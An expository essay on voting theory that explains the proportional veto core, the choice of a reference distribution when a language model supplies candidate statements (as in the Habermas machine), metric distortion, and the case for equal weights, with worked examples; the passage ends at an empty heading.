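# Choosing the reference distribution over alternatives in social choice, and whether people can agree on it

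## Voting over an endless supply of statements: the proportional veto core

Social choice theory studies methods for turning the preferences of many people into one decision. Most of the theory assumes a short, fixed list of alternatives (the things a group could choose), such as five candidates for an office or three dates for a meeting. Each voter ranks the alternatives, and a voting rule determines the winner from these rankings.

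Some groups now vote on pieces of text. A citizens' assembly may want one statement of what its members agree on about immigration, and a language model can supply more candidate statements than anyone could read, so there is no natural list to start from. One family of voting methods lets every group of voters block a share of the alternatives in proportion to the group's size. With an endless supply of statements, these methods need a way to measure what share any set of statements makes up. A probability distribution over the alternatives, called the reference distribution and written D, provides that measure. Different choices of D can give different winners from the same votes, so whoever runs such a vote has to justify D to people who disagree about the issue itself.

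### The Habermas machine

The leading example of voting over machine-written text is the Habermas machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

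A group usually has five members. Each privately writes a short opinion, and the machine then runs a simulated election. One language model generates 16 possible group statements from the question and the opinions. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the 16, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine runs four of these simulated elections, and the real members rank the four winning statements. The same voting rule picks one. The members write critiques of that statement, the machine produces revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

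Both the simulated and the real election use the Schulze rule, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one by a majority wins. If there is none, the rule traces chains of pairwise victories to find a winner. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that handles clones, which are alternatives so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other, because near-copies from one model could otherwise split the vote.

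Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the mediators were fellow participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. The statements also represented minority opinions fairly well. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority position, and a statistical analysis of the texts estimated the weight of minority opinions at 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

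Those figures are averages over many groups, so they do not guarantee anything to the minority in any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, pointing out that the Schulze rule will override a minority for the sake of a slight majority. They also ask whether 16 samples and four finalists are enough, and what "enough" would mean when the model could have written something else. The machine's design does allow a different voting rule. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later discussion of the system, describes the voting step as something designers could adjust to amplify minority voices.

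### Moulin's proportional veto principle

The rule that Chooi and colleagues propose grew out of work on public goods in the 1970s. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, trace it to a procedure that Mueller published in 1978. Every voter submits a proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the remaining alternative they like least. One alternative is left, and no voter ranks it last. But the procedure works only when there is exactly one more alternative than voters, and the result can depend on who goes first.

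Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, moved the veto from individuals to coalitions, and developed the idea in *Voting with Proportional Veto Power* (1982). A coalition here is any group of voters, whether or not they know one another or act together, and its share is its size divided by the number of voters. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, state the principle that x% of the voters should be able to block roughly x% of the outcomes. Under majority rule, by contrast, 51% of the voters hold all the power.

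Ianovski and Kondratev give an example where the two principles conflict. Of 100 people, 60 rank a first, b second and c third, while 40 rank b first, c second and a third. A majority vote elects a. But the 40 all prefer two of the three alternatives to a, which is enough for them to block it under Moulin's principle. No group can block b. If the alternatives are candidates for president, a is a reasonable winner. If they are meeting times, b is better because everyone would attend, whereas 40 people would miss a meeting held at a.

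A coalition blocks an alternative a if all its members prefer a set of other alternatives to a, and that set's share of all the alternatives is more than one minus the coalition's share of the voters. For example, a coalition with 40% of the voters can veto a little less than 40% of the alternatives. If its members agree that more than 60% of the alternatives are better than a, they can veto the rest, including a, and so force the winner to come from the set they prefer. The proportional veto core is the set of alternatives that no coalition blocks.

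Another of Ianovski and Kondratev's elections is small enough to work through in full. It has four voters and five alternatives.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | e, b, c, d, a |
| 2 | b, e, c, d, a |
| 3 | d, b, e, c, a |
| 4 | a, c, d, e, b |

One voter is a quarter of the electorate, so to block an alternative they must prefer more than 75% of the alternatives to it, which means four of the five. Two voters must agree on more than half, which means three. Three voters must agree on two, and all four voters need to agree on only one.

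Voter 1 prefers the other four alternatives to a, which is enough for a single voter to block it, and voter 4 can block b in the same way. No voter ranks d last, but voters 1 and 2 both prefer b, c and e to it, and a pair needs only three such alternatives to block. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer b and e to c, which is enough for three voters to block it. No coalition can block e. Voter 1 ranks e first and so would not join a coalition against it. Voter 4 prefers three alternatives to e, one too few to block it alone. The only alternative that voters 2 and 3 both prefer to e is b. For voters 3 and 4 it is d, and for voters 2 and 4 there is none. The core therefore consists of e alone, which one voter ranks first and none ranks last.

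Moulin proved that with a finite list the core always has at least one member, and that if blocking power depends only on a coalition's size, giving coalitions any more of it would sometimes block every alternative. A voting rule that picks from the core never elects an alternative that more than n/m voters rank last, where n is the number of voters and m the number of alternatives. According to *k-Approval Veto* (2025), this is the best possible protection for minorities against their bottom choices. However, the core can be large. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if voters rank a fixed list at random, the core's average size approaches half the list as the number of voters grows. The core rules out bad compromises but often leaves several acceptable ones.

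### Infinitely many alternatives

All of this depends on counting alternatives. "Four of the five alternatives" is clear, but "80% of all the statements a model could write" means nothing until someone says how to measure the 80%. Chooi and colleagues measure it with the reference distribution D, which gives every set of alternatives a mass between 0 and 1 that replaces the count. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) set a partial precedent for finite lists by allowing arbitrary weights on both alternatives and voters.

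In the new definition, a coalition T blocks an alternative a if there is a set S of alternatives such that every member of T prefers everything in S to a, and

mass of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

Here |T| is the number of voters in the coalition, n is the total number of voters, and ε (epsilon) is a slack that makes blocking harder. To block, a coalition of 30% of voters needs a set with mass above 0.70 when ε is 0, and above 0.75 when ε is 0.05. When the list of alternatives is finite, every alternative has equal mass, and ε is 0, the definition reduces to Moulin's.

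We can also use the slack to grade alternatives. An alternative's critical epsilon is the smallest nonnegative ε at which no coalition blocks it. Each coalition's value is its share plus the total mass of the alternatives that all its members prefer to the one being graded, minus one. The critical epsilon is the largest of these values, or 0 if none is positive. In the four-voter election, with a mass of 0.2 on each alternative, e scores 0. Alternative b scores 0.05, because voter 4 alone has a share of 0.25 and prefers alternatives with a total mass of 0.8. Alternatives d and c score 0.10 and 0.15. Alternative a scores worst, at 0.55, because three of the four voters rank it last.

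So b and a are both outside the core, but b is only slightly outside and a is far outside. Chooi and colleagues interpret the number as the fraction of voters in each coalition that one would have to ignore for every objection to fail. Checking every coalition is impractical for large electorates, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added voter. For a finite list with equal masses, they adapt a method of Ianovski and Kondratev that turns the search into a standard network-flow problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

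The slack ε is needed because, without it, the core of an infinite set of alternatives can be empty. In a counterexample from Chooi and colleagues, the alternatives are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, alternative i has mass 1/2^i, and every voter prefers higher numbers. All voters therefore prefer alternative i + 1 to alternative i. The coalition of all voters has a share of 1, so at ε = 0 it can block an alternative with any set that its members all prefer and that has positive mass. The next alternative is always such a set, so every alternative is blocked and the core is empty.

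Adding a small slack ε solves this problem. With ε = 0.1, the voters can block number 3, because the alternatives above it have a combined mass of 0.125, but they cannot block number 4, because the alternatives above it have a combined mass of only 0.0625. The core is then number 4 and everything above it, with a combined mass of 0.125.

This mass could not have been below 0.1, because Chooi and colleagues prove that the core has a mass of at least ε for any ε above 0. The proof is based on Moulin's voting by veto. The voters take turns, each removing a mass of (1 − ε)/n from what remains, starting with what they like least. After the last turn, a mass of ε is left. Suppose that a coalition T blocks a surviving alternative a by means of a set S. Since a was available throughout, the members of T removed only alternatives they liked no better than a, all of which lie outside S. By the definition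 of blocking, the mass outside S is less than |T|/n − ε. But the members of T together removed a mass of |T|/n × (1 − ε), which is at least |T|/n − ε. They would have removed everything outside S, including a, so a could not have survived. Everything left is therefore in the core.

### Finding common ground by sampling

The size result means that a random draw from D is in the core with probability at least ε. At ε = 0.1, thirty draws include a member of the core with probability at least 95%. Identifying which of the thirty is in the core takes many more draws.

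The algorithm that Chooi and colleagues propose is short. Draw a number of alternatives from D. Pick a voter at random, ask which of the remaining alternatives that voter likes least, and strike it out. Repeat with newly drawn voters until one alternative is left. This is Mueller's procedure again, with a random sample of voters and of alternatives. The survivor is always in the core of the sample, and if the sample is large enough it is very probably in the core of the whole population at slack ε as well. If δ is the probability of failure that one will accept, the required number of draws is

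(8/ε²) × ln[ (32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ)) ],

where ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction 32/(ε²δ) is 64,000 and the whole expression comes to about 10,800. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to about 48,000.

Neither the number of voters nor D appears in the formula, so a town and a country need the same sample size, and the organisers need to know nothing about D except how to draw from it. Each drawn alternative outside the core is blocked by at least one coalition with a set of alternatives it prefers. If the sample reproduces the coalition's share of the voters and the set's share under D to within ε/4 each, the coalition also blocks that alternative within the sample. The sample therefore has to preserve at most one such pair per draw, however many coalitions the electorate contains.

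At the sample size this bound gives, the first voter would have to find the worst of some 10,800 statements. Chooi and colleagues show how to replace that task with choices between two statements, but the total then comes to about 58 million choices, which no assembly could make. Any real use at that scale would have to rely on predicted preferences, as the first stage of the Habermas machine already does. The formula also doesn't support using only 16 samples, since it gives 67 even at ε = 1, where the guarantee is empty because no coalition can block anything.

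The formula covers the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. In a test by Chooi and colleagues, a language model played 100 voters, each based on a written description of a person. A close relative of the algorithm was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of their 100 statements. On each of six political topics, the statements it chose had an average critical epsilon of 0.0014 or less against the full set. This is encouraging, but on five of the six topics a statement picked at random also averaged about 0.01 or less, so most of the test was not hard. Another limitation is that the same model played every voter.

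Chooi and colleagues prove that any algorithm that works for every possible D needs at least on the order of 1/ε² draws. Suppose there are two statements and the electorate splits evenly between them. If D puts slightly more than 0.5 + ε of its mass on the first statement, the half that prefers it can block the second, and the first is the only member of the core. If D leans equally far the other way, the second is the only member. Voters vote the same way in both cases, so an algorithm has to draw often enough to tell which way D leans.

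### Language models as a source of alternatives

The obvious source of statements is a language model. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Every complete text therefore has some probability of appearing. The sampling distribution is the set of these probabilities for a given model, prompt (the instructions and other text the model starts from) and settings, such as how often the program picks unlikely words.

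A sampling distribution can serve as D. Suppose 70 of every 100 statements a model writes favour lowering the voting age. Those statements have a mass of about 0.7. If 40% of the voters all prefer every one of them to some other statement, those voters can block that other statement, because 0.7 is more than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The choice of model matters. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote for other purposes. A post-trained model, such as the chatbots the public uses, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Tessler and colleagues started with the base model Chinchilla and trained it further to write good group statements. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer of the system, reports that they selected the training examples by participants' quality ratings. The model's prompt also contains the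 group's opinions. The statements it is likely to write therefore reflect its original training text, earlier participants' preferences and the current group's views, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

In *Habermolt* (2026), a successor to the Habermas machine, the alternatives don't all come from one central model. Each participant has an AI agent, which can add statements when it judges that an important position is missing. Letting agents add statements does not settle how much each statement should count, and a method based on the veto core would still need a reference distribution D.

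The guarantees of Chooi and colleagues hold for any D, including one that produces almost nothing but one party's slogans. They concede that the distribution "must be carefully chosen to be broadly acceptable to the voters", but they take it as given in their theorems, which leaves open who chooses it.

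## How the distribution sets the power of each group

How much a group benefits from the guarantees of Chooi and colleagues depends on the reference distribution D that the organisers pick. The effect is easiest to see in a vote between two alternatives.

### Two alternatives

Suppose that a share p of the voters prefers alternative a, everyone else prefers b, and D puts mass q on a and 1 − q on b. The supporters of a can block b if the mass of a is more than one minus their share, that is, if p + q > 1. By the same rule, the supporters of b can block a if 1 − q > p, or p + q < 1. So a wins when p + q is above 1 and loses when it is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, neither side can block and both alternatives are in the core.

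One percentage point of mass offsets one percentage point of voters, so D acts like a second electorate of the same size, in which a share q votes for a. The alternative with a simple majority across the two electorates combined wins. If 55% of the real voters want a but D gives it a mass of only 0.40, the sum is 0.95, which is less than 1, so b wins.

We can also read the rule as a quota in which a needs more than 1 − q of the votes. At q = 0.5 this is majority rule, and at q = 1/3 it is a two-thirds requirement. At q = 0.05, a needs more than 95% of the votes and b can win with just over 5%. A citizens' assembly that uses a model that writes one side's statement one time in twenty is in effect setting a 95% quota for that side, though no assembly would announce such a quota.

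Chooi and colleagues give a case where a lopsided D seems right. A language model writes an even-handed summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. The insult has a mass of 0.01, so any group with more than 1% of the voters can block it, and it could win outright only if more than 99% of the voters preferred it. They see the low mass as a sign of how fringe the insult is. But the same thresholds would apply to a reasonable demand that the model wrote just as rarely.

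Their proof that every algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² draws from D (Theorem 5.1 in their paper) uses the same addition, with the voters split evenly so that only q matters. A companion theorem swaps the roles. D gives each alternative a mass of 0.5, the voters lean slightly one way, and the algorithm must ask voters on the order of 1/ε² questions. In the worst case, learning which way D leans therefore takes about as much sampling as learning which way the voters lean.

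### An electorate split 60 to 40

The next example adds a compromise, c, which everyone ranks second. Sixty percent of voters rank a first and b third, and the other 40% rank b first and a third.

Only the 40% could block a, because the other voters rank it first. To do so, the 40% need a set with a mass above 0.6 that they prefer to a. They prefer both b and c, which together have a mass of 1 minus that of a, so a survives if its mass is at least 0.4. In the same way, the 60% can block b unless its mass is at least 0.6. Alternative c survives unless a has a mass above 0.4, which lets the 60% block c, or b has a mass above 0.6, which lets the 40% block c.

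Here are three distributions applied to the same votes. The last three columns give each alternative's critical epsilon, the smallest slack at which no coalition blocks it.

| Mass on a, b, c | Winner | Critical epsilon of a | Critical epsilon of b | Critical epsilon of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | c | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | a | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05, 0.65, 0.3 | b | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 |

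With the same votes, each of the three alternatives wins under one of these distributions. Under the last distribution, the winner is the alternative that 60% of the voters rank last.

The compromise c wins when neither a nor b has enough mass to eliminate it. Its own mass helps only by leaving less for the other two, so equal mass on a and b does not guarantee that it wins. With masses of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 on a, b and c, a wins, while with 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, c wins. If a model generates arguments for both sides equally often but rarely generates a compromise, the result will favour the larger side.

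A small change in the distribution can change the winner. If b has a mass of 0.3 and the mass of a rises from 0.39 to 0.41 while that of c falls from 0.31 to 0.29, the winner changes from c to a. The critical epsilons change only slightly, and c's is just 0.01 after the shift. In general, if two distributions never differ by more than 0.05 in the mass they give to any set, no alternative's critical epsilon can differ by more than 0.05 between them, because a coalition's value is its share plus the mass of the set it prefers, minus one. People who nearly agree about D will therefore nearly agree about how good each alternative is, even when their distributions give different winners.

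### The threshold for a group

A group with a share t of the voters can block every alternative outside a set F if all its members prefer everything in F to everything outside it and F has a mass above 1 − t under the reference distribution. The winner must then come from F. A group with 60% of the voters needs F to have a mass above 0.40, a 30% group needs more than 0.70, and a 10% group needs more than 0.90.

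Suppose two groups each make up 30% of a city. Under D, the statements acceptable to the first group have a mass of 0.75, and those acceptable to the second have a mass of 0.40. The first group can rule out everything it finds unacceptable, because those statements have a mass of only 0.25, which is less than its share of the voters. The second group is just as large and united, but the statements it finds unacceptable have a mass of 0.60. To rule them all out, it would need allies who agree about those statements and make up more than another 30% of the voters. A group whose acceptable statements are rare in D therefore has little power to ensure that the winner is one of them.

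The second group keeps some veto power. If its members agree on which statements are worst, they can block those statements up to a mass of just under 0.30. But the unacceptable statements have a mass of 0.60, so at least half of that mass remains unblocked. A 30% group with a shared ranking can ensure that the winner is no worse than the 30th percentile of D in that ranking. The percentile is the same whatever D is, but a statement at the 30th percentile may be quite good under one distribution and offensive under another.

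Agreement within the group matters too, because a coalition can only use statements that all its members prefer. Suppose the 30% consists of two equal halves, and each half has acceptable statements of mass 0.75. The two sets overlap in a mass of only 0.50. Together the halves need more than 0.70 but have only the 0.50 they share. Each half alone is 15% of the voters and needs more than 0.85, but has only 0.75.

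Even a unanimous electorate needs a set of statements with some mass to block anything. If every voter's favourite is a statement the model never writes, its mass is 0 and the voters cannot use it to block.

### Weights on a finite list

Voting theorists have studied the same question for finite lists of alternatives, where D is a weight on each alternative. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* defines a (p,q)-veto core, where p is now a list of weights for the voters, representing their veto power, and q is a list of weights for the alternatives, representing their public support. Each list adds up to 1. When all voters have equal weight and q is D, the (p,q)-veto core is the core of Chooi and colleagues without slack.

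An equivalent test involves no coalitions. Alternative x is in the core if voters can assign all their veto power, each only to alternatives they like no better than x, so that every alternative receives exactly its weight. In the 60/40 electorate with a weight of 1/3 on each alternative, c passes. The 40% must assign 1/3 to a, which leaves them about 0.07, and the 60% must assign 1/3 to b, which leaves them about 0.27. The remainders add up to 1/3, exactly the weight of c. Alternative a fails because the 40% rank it last and so must assign it all 0.40 of their veto power, which is more than its weight of 1/3.

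*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) proves a lemma which implies that some alternative always passes, whatever the weights. So every D on a finite list gives a winner, and we cannot rule out a bad D for causing deadlock.

The test also leads to a simple voting procedure. Each alternative starts with support equal to its weight. For one unit of time, each voter drains support from their least favourite remaining alternative at a rate equal to the voter's share, with all voters acting at the same time. If that alternative has no support left, the voter eliminates it and moves on to their next worst. Whatever remains at the end wins.

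Suppose a, b and c have masses of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.3. The 40% minority uses up the support of a after an eighth of the time, then turns to c, which runs out at seven-eighths. By then the 60% majority has removed 0.525 from b, leaving 0.125. Everyone now removes support from b, which runs out exactly at the end. The minority's favourite, b, wins because it started with more support than the majority could remove.

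### Metric distortion

Most of the attention has gone to two sets of weights, one that weights all alternatives equally and one that weights each alternative by its share of first-place votes. In the 60/40 electorate, c wins under equal weights (the first row of the table above), and a wins under the first-place shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 (the second row).

To compare such rules, theorists use a measure called metric distortion. They represent voters and alternatives as points in a space, where the distance between a voter and an alternative stands for how much the voter dislikes it. The best alternative is the one with the smallest total distance to all voters. A voting rule uses only the voters' rankings, so it may not choose the best alternative. Its distortion is the largest ratio of its winner's total distance to the best alternative's, over all elections and all spaces that fit the rankings,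 so a rule that always chose the best alternative would have a distortion of 1.

Suppose there are two alternatives, x and y, that x wins, and that a share s of the voters prefers x. In the worst case for x, its supporters stand halfway between the two and barely prefer it, while everyone else stands exactly on y. If x and y are 2 apart, the voters' average distance is s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s to x and s to y. The ratio of these distances is 2/s − 1.

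With one voter on each side, s is 1/2 and the ratio is 3. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), this election was the original proof that no deterministic rule, meaning one without a lottery, can have a distortion below 3. Using a lottery, Frank (2026) lowered the distortion to 5/2 in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, with a rule based partly on the draining procedure. Half of the time, this rule draws the winner with probabilities proportional to each alternative's average support over the whole process.

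The formula also measures how much harm a lopsided D can do. If D puts a mass of 0.05 on a, then b can win with barely more than 5% of the votes, and b's total distance can be almost 39 times that of a.

Weighting each alternative by its first-place votes achieves the optimal distortion of 3. To see why, suppose that x is in the core with these weights, and let y be any rival. An alternative's weight consists of the voters who rank it first, so the spending test pairs each voter v with a voter w such that v likes x at least as much as w's favourite. Voter v is then no farther from x than from w's favourite. By the triangle inequality, the distance from v to w's favourite is at most the distance from v to y, plus the distance from y to w, plus the distance from w to w's favourite. This last distance is no longer than the distance from w to y. So the distance from v to x is at most the distance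 from v to y plus twice the distance from w to y. Each voter appears once as v and once as w, so summing over all pairs shows that the total distance from voters to x is at most three times the total distance to y.

These weights give minorities little protection against a majority. If 51% of the voters rank the same alternative first, it has a mass of 0.51. Those voters can then block every other alternative, since that requires a mass of only more than 0.49. The other 49% cannot block the majority's favourite, however bad it is for them, because voters who rank an alternative last can block it on that ground alone only if they outnumber the voters who rank it first.

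Equal weights, by contrast, give the strongest protection against last choices, but with m alternatives the distortion rises to 2m − 1. Suppose there are ten alternatives and 90% of the voters prefer the same rival to x. To block x, they need a mass above 0.10, but the rival has exactly 0.10, so they cannot do so if they agree on nothing else. With a hundred alternatives, the same can happen to 99% of the voters, and the distortion is 199. The problem should usually be smaller with real statements, since people who love one statement will probably also like its near-copies, which add to the mass they can use.

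Berger, Feldman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Metric Distortion with Predictions* that, for weights in general, the distortion is at most 1 + 2/μ, where μ is the smallest ratio of an alternative's weight to its share of the first-place votes. In the third row of the table, a has a weight of 0.05 and 60% of the first-place votes, so μ is 1/12 and the limit is 25. The limit is loose for this election, where b's total distance can be at most 4 times that of the best alternative.

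The limit is of little use when a language model supplies D, because a voter's single favourite among all possible texts has a mass close to 0, so μ is close to 0 as well. The organisers would first have to group the texts into a manageable number of positions, and they would have to defend that grouping too.

Metric distortion is one possible standard for choosing D. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* acknowledges that the distance assumption may seem curious and treats the measure as a stress test, because a rule that does reasonably well in every space that fits the rankings is unlikely to behave unreasonably. But the test adds up distances, which favours the majority. In the 60/40 electorate, a can have at most 2.33 times the total distance of the best alternative, while b and c can each have 4 times. By this standard the compromise, c, is no better than b,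 which most voters rank last. In the worst case for c, the 60% stand exactly on a, and c is as far from them as b is.

Other spaces fit the same rankings and make c the best choice. In one of them, a, c and b are at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, with the 60% at 2.4 and the 40% at 7.6. Everyone there likes the compromise almost as much as their favourite. The average distance is 2.6 for c, 4.48 for a and 5.52 for b. We can't tell from the rankings which of these spaces we are in, so someone who believes most people would find a compromise acceptable has a reason not to choose D by its worst-case distortion.

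### Between the majority and the minority

There are also choices between the two extremes. In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study a voting rule with an adjustable parameter k. Each voter approves their k favourite alternatives and has k vetoes. An alternative's score starts as its number of approvals. Each veto works up from the voter's least favourite remaining alternative, eliminating alternatives with a score of zero until it reaches one with points left, and takes one point from it. The alternatives that remain after all the vetoes are the winners.

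When each voter approves only their top choice (k = 1), an alternative's score is its number of first-place votes. When each voter approves all m alternatives (k = m), the weights are equal and the possible winners are the members of Moulin's core. In the 60/40 electorate, k = 2 gives a, b and c weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the compromise, c, wins.

To measure the protection of minorities, Kizilkaya and Kempe consider a group whose members all rank some set of alternatives below everything else. A rule has protection ℓ if none of these alternatives can win whenever the group's share of the voters is larger than the number of alternatives in the set divided by ℓ. At ℓ = 1 this promises nothing. At ℓ = 2 it means that an alternative cannot win if more than half of the voters rank it last. The strongest level is ℓ = m. They prove that their rule has protection of at least k and a distortion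 of 2 × min(k + 1, m) − 1. For ten alternatives, this gives:

| k | Share of voters sure to keep out a shared last choice | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guarantee at this level | 3 |
| 2 | more than 50% | 5 |
| 4 | more than 25% | 9 |
| 5 | more than 20% | 11 |
| 10 | more than 10% | 19 |

Protecting smaller groups steadily increases the distortion when we add up everyone's distances. If we look only at the voter farthest from the winner, the distortion is 3 for every k, which is the best any deterministic rule can do. Kizilkaya and Kempe also look at the voter at a given percentile of distance. At k = 1, the distortion is at most 5 for the median voter and for every percentile above the median. At k = 9, that limit holds only from the 90th percentile up, and the distortion for the median voter has no limit. So the measures based on badly placed voters, which seem suited to minorities,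 do not improve as the protection level does. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this mismatch as an open question.

The protection level k would be hard to use with an unlimited supply of statements, because it counts each wording as a separate statement. With k = 10 and a list of 10,000 statements, a 30% group can be sure of blocking at most two. That is almost no protection if the position it objects to appears in hundreds of wordings. Raising k as the list grows restores the protection, but then the distortion grows without limit.

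### Tilting the weights towards a prediction

Organisers might instead give extra mass to statements they expect to be good. Berger and colleagues study a simple version of this, in which a machine-learning system or some other source predicts which alternative is best. The organisers choose a confidence level δ between 0 and 1, then multiply all the first-place weights by (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) and add 2δ/(1 + δ) to the weight of the predicted alternative.

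With two alternatives and these weights, the p + q rule elects the predicted alternative if it has more than (1 − δ)/2 of the votes, which is a third when δ = 1/3. The distortion is 2/s − 1, where s is the smallest share of the votes with which the worse alternative can win. If the prediction is wrong, the predicted alternative can win with just over (1 − δ)/2 of the votes, so the distortion is (3 + δ)/(1 − δ). If the prediction is right, the other alternative needs more than (1 + δ)/2 of the votes to win, so the distortion is (3 − δ)/(1 + δ).

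Berger and colleagues prove that the same two figures hold for any number of alternatives, and that no deterministic rule can improve one without worsening the other. At δ = 1/3, the distortion falls from 3 to 2 if the prediction is correct and rises to 5 if it is wrong. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (2026) describes this result as a cautionary precedent for using predictions in similar problems.

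A prediction that is only slightly wrong does less harm. Berger and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the predicted alternative and the best one, divided by the voters' average distance from the best one. If this error is at most 2, the distortion is at most 3 for every δ.

The tilt also gives power to whoever supplies the prediction. In the 60/40 electorate, any δ above 0.2 makes the predicted alternative the only winner, whether that is a, b or c. At δ = 0.2, the guarantees are 2.33 for a correct prediction and 4 for a wrong one, so organisers who had not worked through an example might think the adjustment is modest.

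The gain from a correct prediction also depends on the assumption that dislike behaves like distance. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) drops this assumption and requires only that each voter's values for the alternatives add up to 1. Without a prediction, the best possible distortion in this setting grows with the square of the number of alternatives. Knowing the best alternative in advance barely helps, because any rule whose distortion is guaranteed to be finite when the prediction is wrong still has distortion of that order when the prediction is right.

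## Equal weight for every alternative

Making all the weights equal is the simplest way to stop anyone from skewing them. Nobody has to predict which alternative is best or judge which ones matter, and any voter can check the weights by counting the alternatives. An organiser who wanted extra weight for one alternative would have to give its opponents a reason they could accept, and equal weight avoids that argument. It also protects against last choices.

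### Neutrality on a finite list

Voting theory has a formal version of this case. A rule is neutral if it treats all alternatives alike, so that swapping two of them on every ballot also swaps them in the result. Suppose that D puts a mass of 0.6 on a and 0.4 on b, and that the voters split evenly, so a wins. If we swap a and b on every ballot, a neutral rule would have to elect b, but the votes are still evenly split and a wins again. Among weights fixed before the vote, only equal ones avoid violating neutrality in this way.

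Chooi and colleagues make the stronger claim that any neutral rule implicitly weights the alternatives equally. That goes too far, because weights can depend on the votes. If an alternative's weight is its share of the first-place votes, swapping two alternatives on every ballot also swaps their weights, so the rule is neutral even when the weights are unequal. Neutrality is therefore an argument against unequal weights fixed in advance, which an organiser could abuse, but it does not require equal weights.

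### Measuring policies by their volume

When there are infinitely many alternatives, length, area or volume can replace counting. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses volume to choose a policy for an AI system that acts for many people who want different things. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and each person has a reward function that scores the actions. The obvious method, picking the policy with the highest total reward across people, depends on the units of each person's rewards, which nothing fixes. Doubling all of one person's rewards doesn't change how that person ranks the policies, but it can change which policy has the highest total.

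Alamdari and colleagues therefore use only the rankings. They describe each policy by the share of time the system spends on each action in each situation, and treat these shares as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid. They weight each set of policies by its share of the solid's volume, so the veto core applies with a uniform D.

A small example shows the appeal. Suppose an office robot spends each hour either cleaning or delivering parcels. Sixty percent of the staff want as much cleaning as possible, and the other 40% want as much delivery as possible. Each policy is a number x from 0 to 1, the share of hours spent cleaning. At x = 0.5, the 60% prefer every policy with more cleaning. Those are half of all policies, more than the 40% the group needs to block x = 0.5. The group can likewise block any other policy below 0.6, and the 40%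 can block any policy above 0.6. Without slack, the core is the single policy x = 0.6, so the robot cleans 60% of the time. Maximizing the sum of equal-sized rewards would have it clean all the time.

Volume also supports guarantees for individuals. Babichenko and co-authors introduced quantile shares in 2023 for dividing goods that cannot be split, such as the contents of a house. Each heir judges a bundle by how it ranks among the bundles they would get if every good went to a random heir. Alamdari and colleagues apply the idea to policies and prove much stronger guarantees than in the original setting. In their version, a person judges a policy by the share of policies, measured by volume, that are no better for them.

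Strong guarantees are possible because of a geometric fact. Any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the time shares, so the policies that are no better for that person than the one at the centre of mass make up one side of such a cut. Everyone therefore likes that policy at least as much as about 37% of all policies, however many people there are. In the veto core, by contrast, one person in a group of 1,000 can be sure of avoiding only the worst 0.1%. The geometric argument works only for alternatives that can be averaged, which rules out statements about immigration, for example.

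### When the favourites have no mass

Chooi and colleagues give an example in which equal weight fails badly. The alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Of 100 voters, 99 like only 0 and the other likes only 1. Only these two numbers should matter, but the uniform distribution gives each a mass of zero because a single point has no length.

The 99 voters are then almost powerless. To block 0.5, for example, they need a set of alternatives that they all prefer to it and that has a mass above 0.01, but the only alternative they prefer is 0, which has no mass. The hundredth voter may be more powerful than all of them. If that voter breaks ties by ranking 0 last, the alternatives ranked above 0 have a mass of 1, which is more than the 0.99 that a single voter needs, and one person can therefore block the alternative the other 99 want. Moving a little more than 1% of the mass to 0 corrects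 this, because the 99 can then block everything else and the hundredth voter cannot block 0.

The same thing can happen on a finite list. If the list has 100 numbers, each has a mass of 0.01, and the 99 numbers other than 0 have a total mass of 0.99, which is not quite enough for the hundredth voter to block 0. If someone adds a number that nobody wants, the numbers other than 0 have a total mass of 100/101, or about 0.9901, and the hundredth voter can block 0.

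A defender of equal weight could answer that preferences are rarely so abrupt. If the 99 preferred smaller numbers and the hundredth voter larger ones, the reasoning about the robot would apply, and the core would be 0.01, which is very close to what the 99 want. This is a good answer for budgets and tax rates, but a weaker one for texts, where adding "not" can turn a voter's favourite statement into their least favourite.

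### Rescaling a variable

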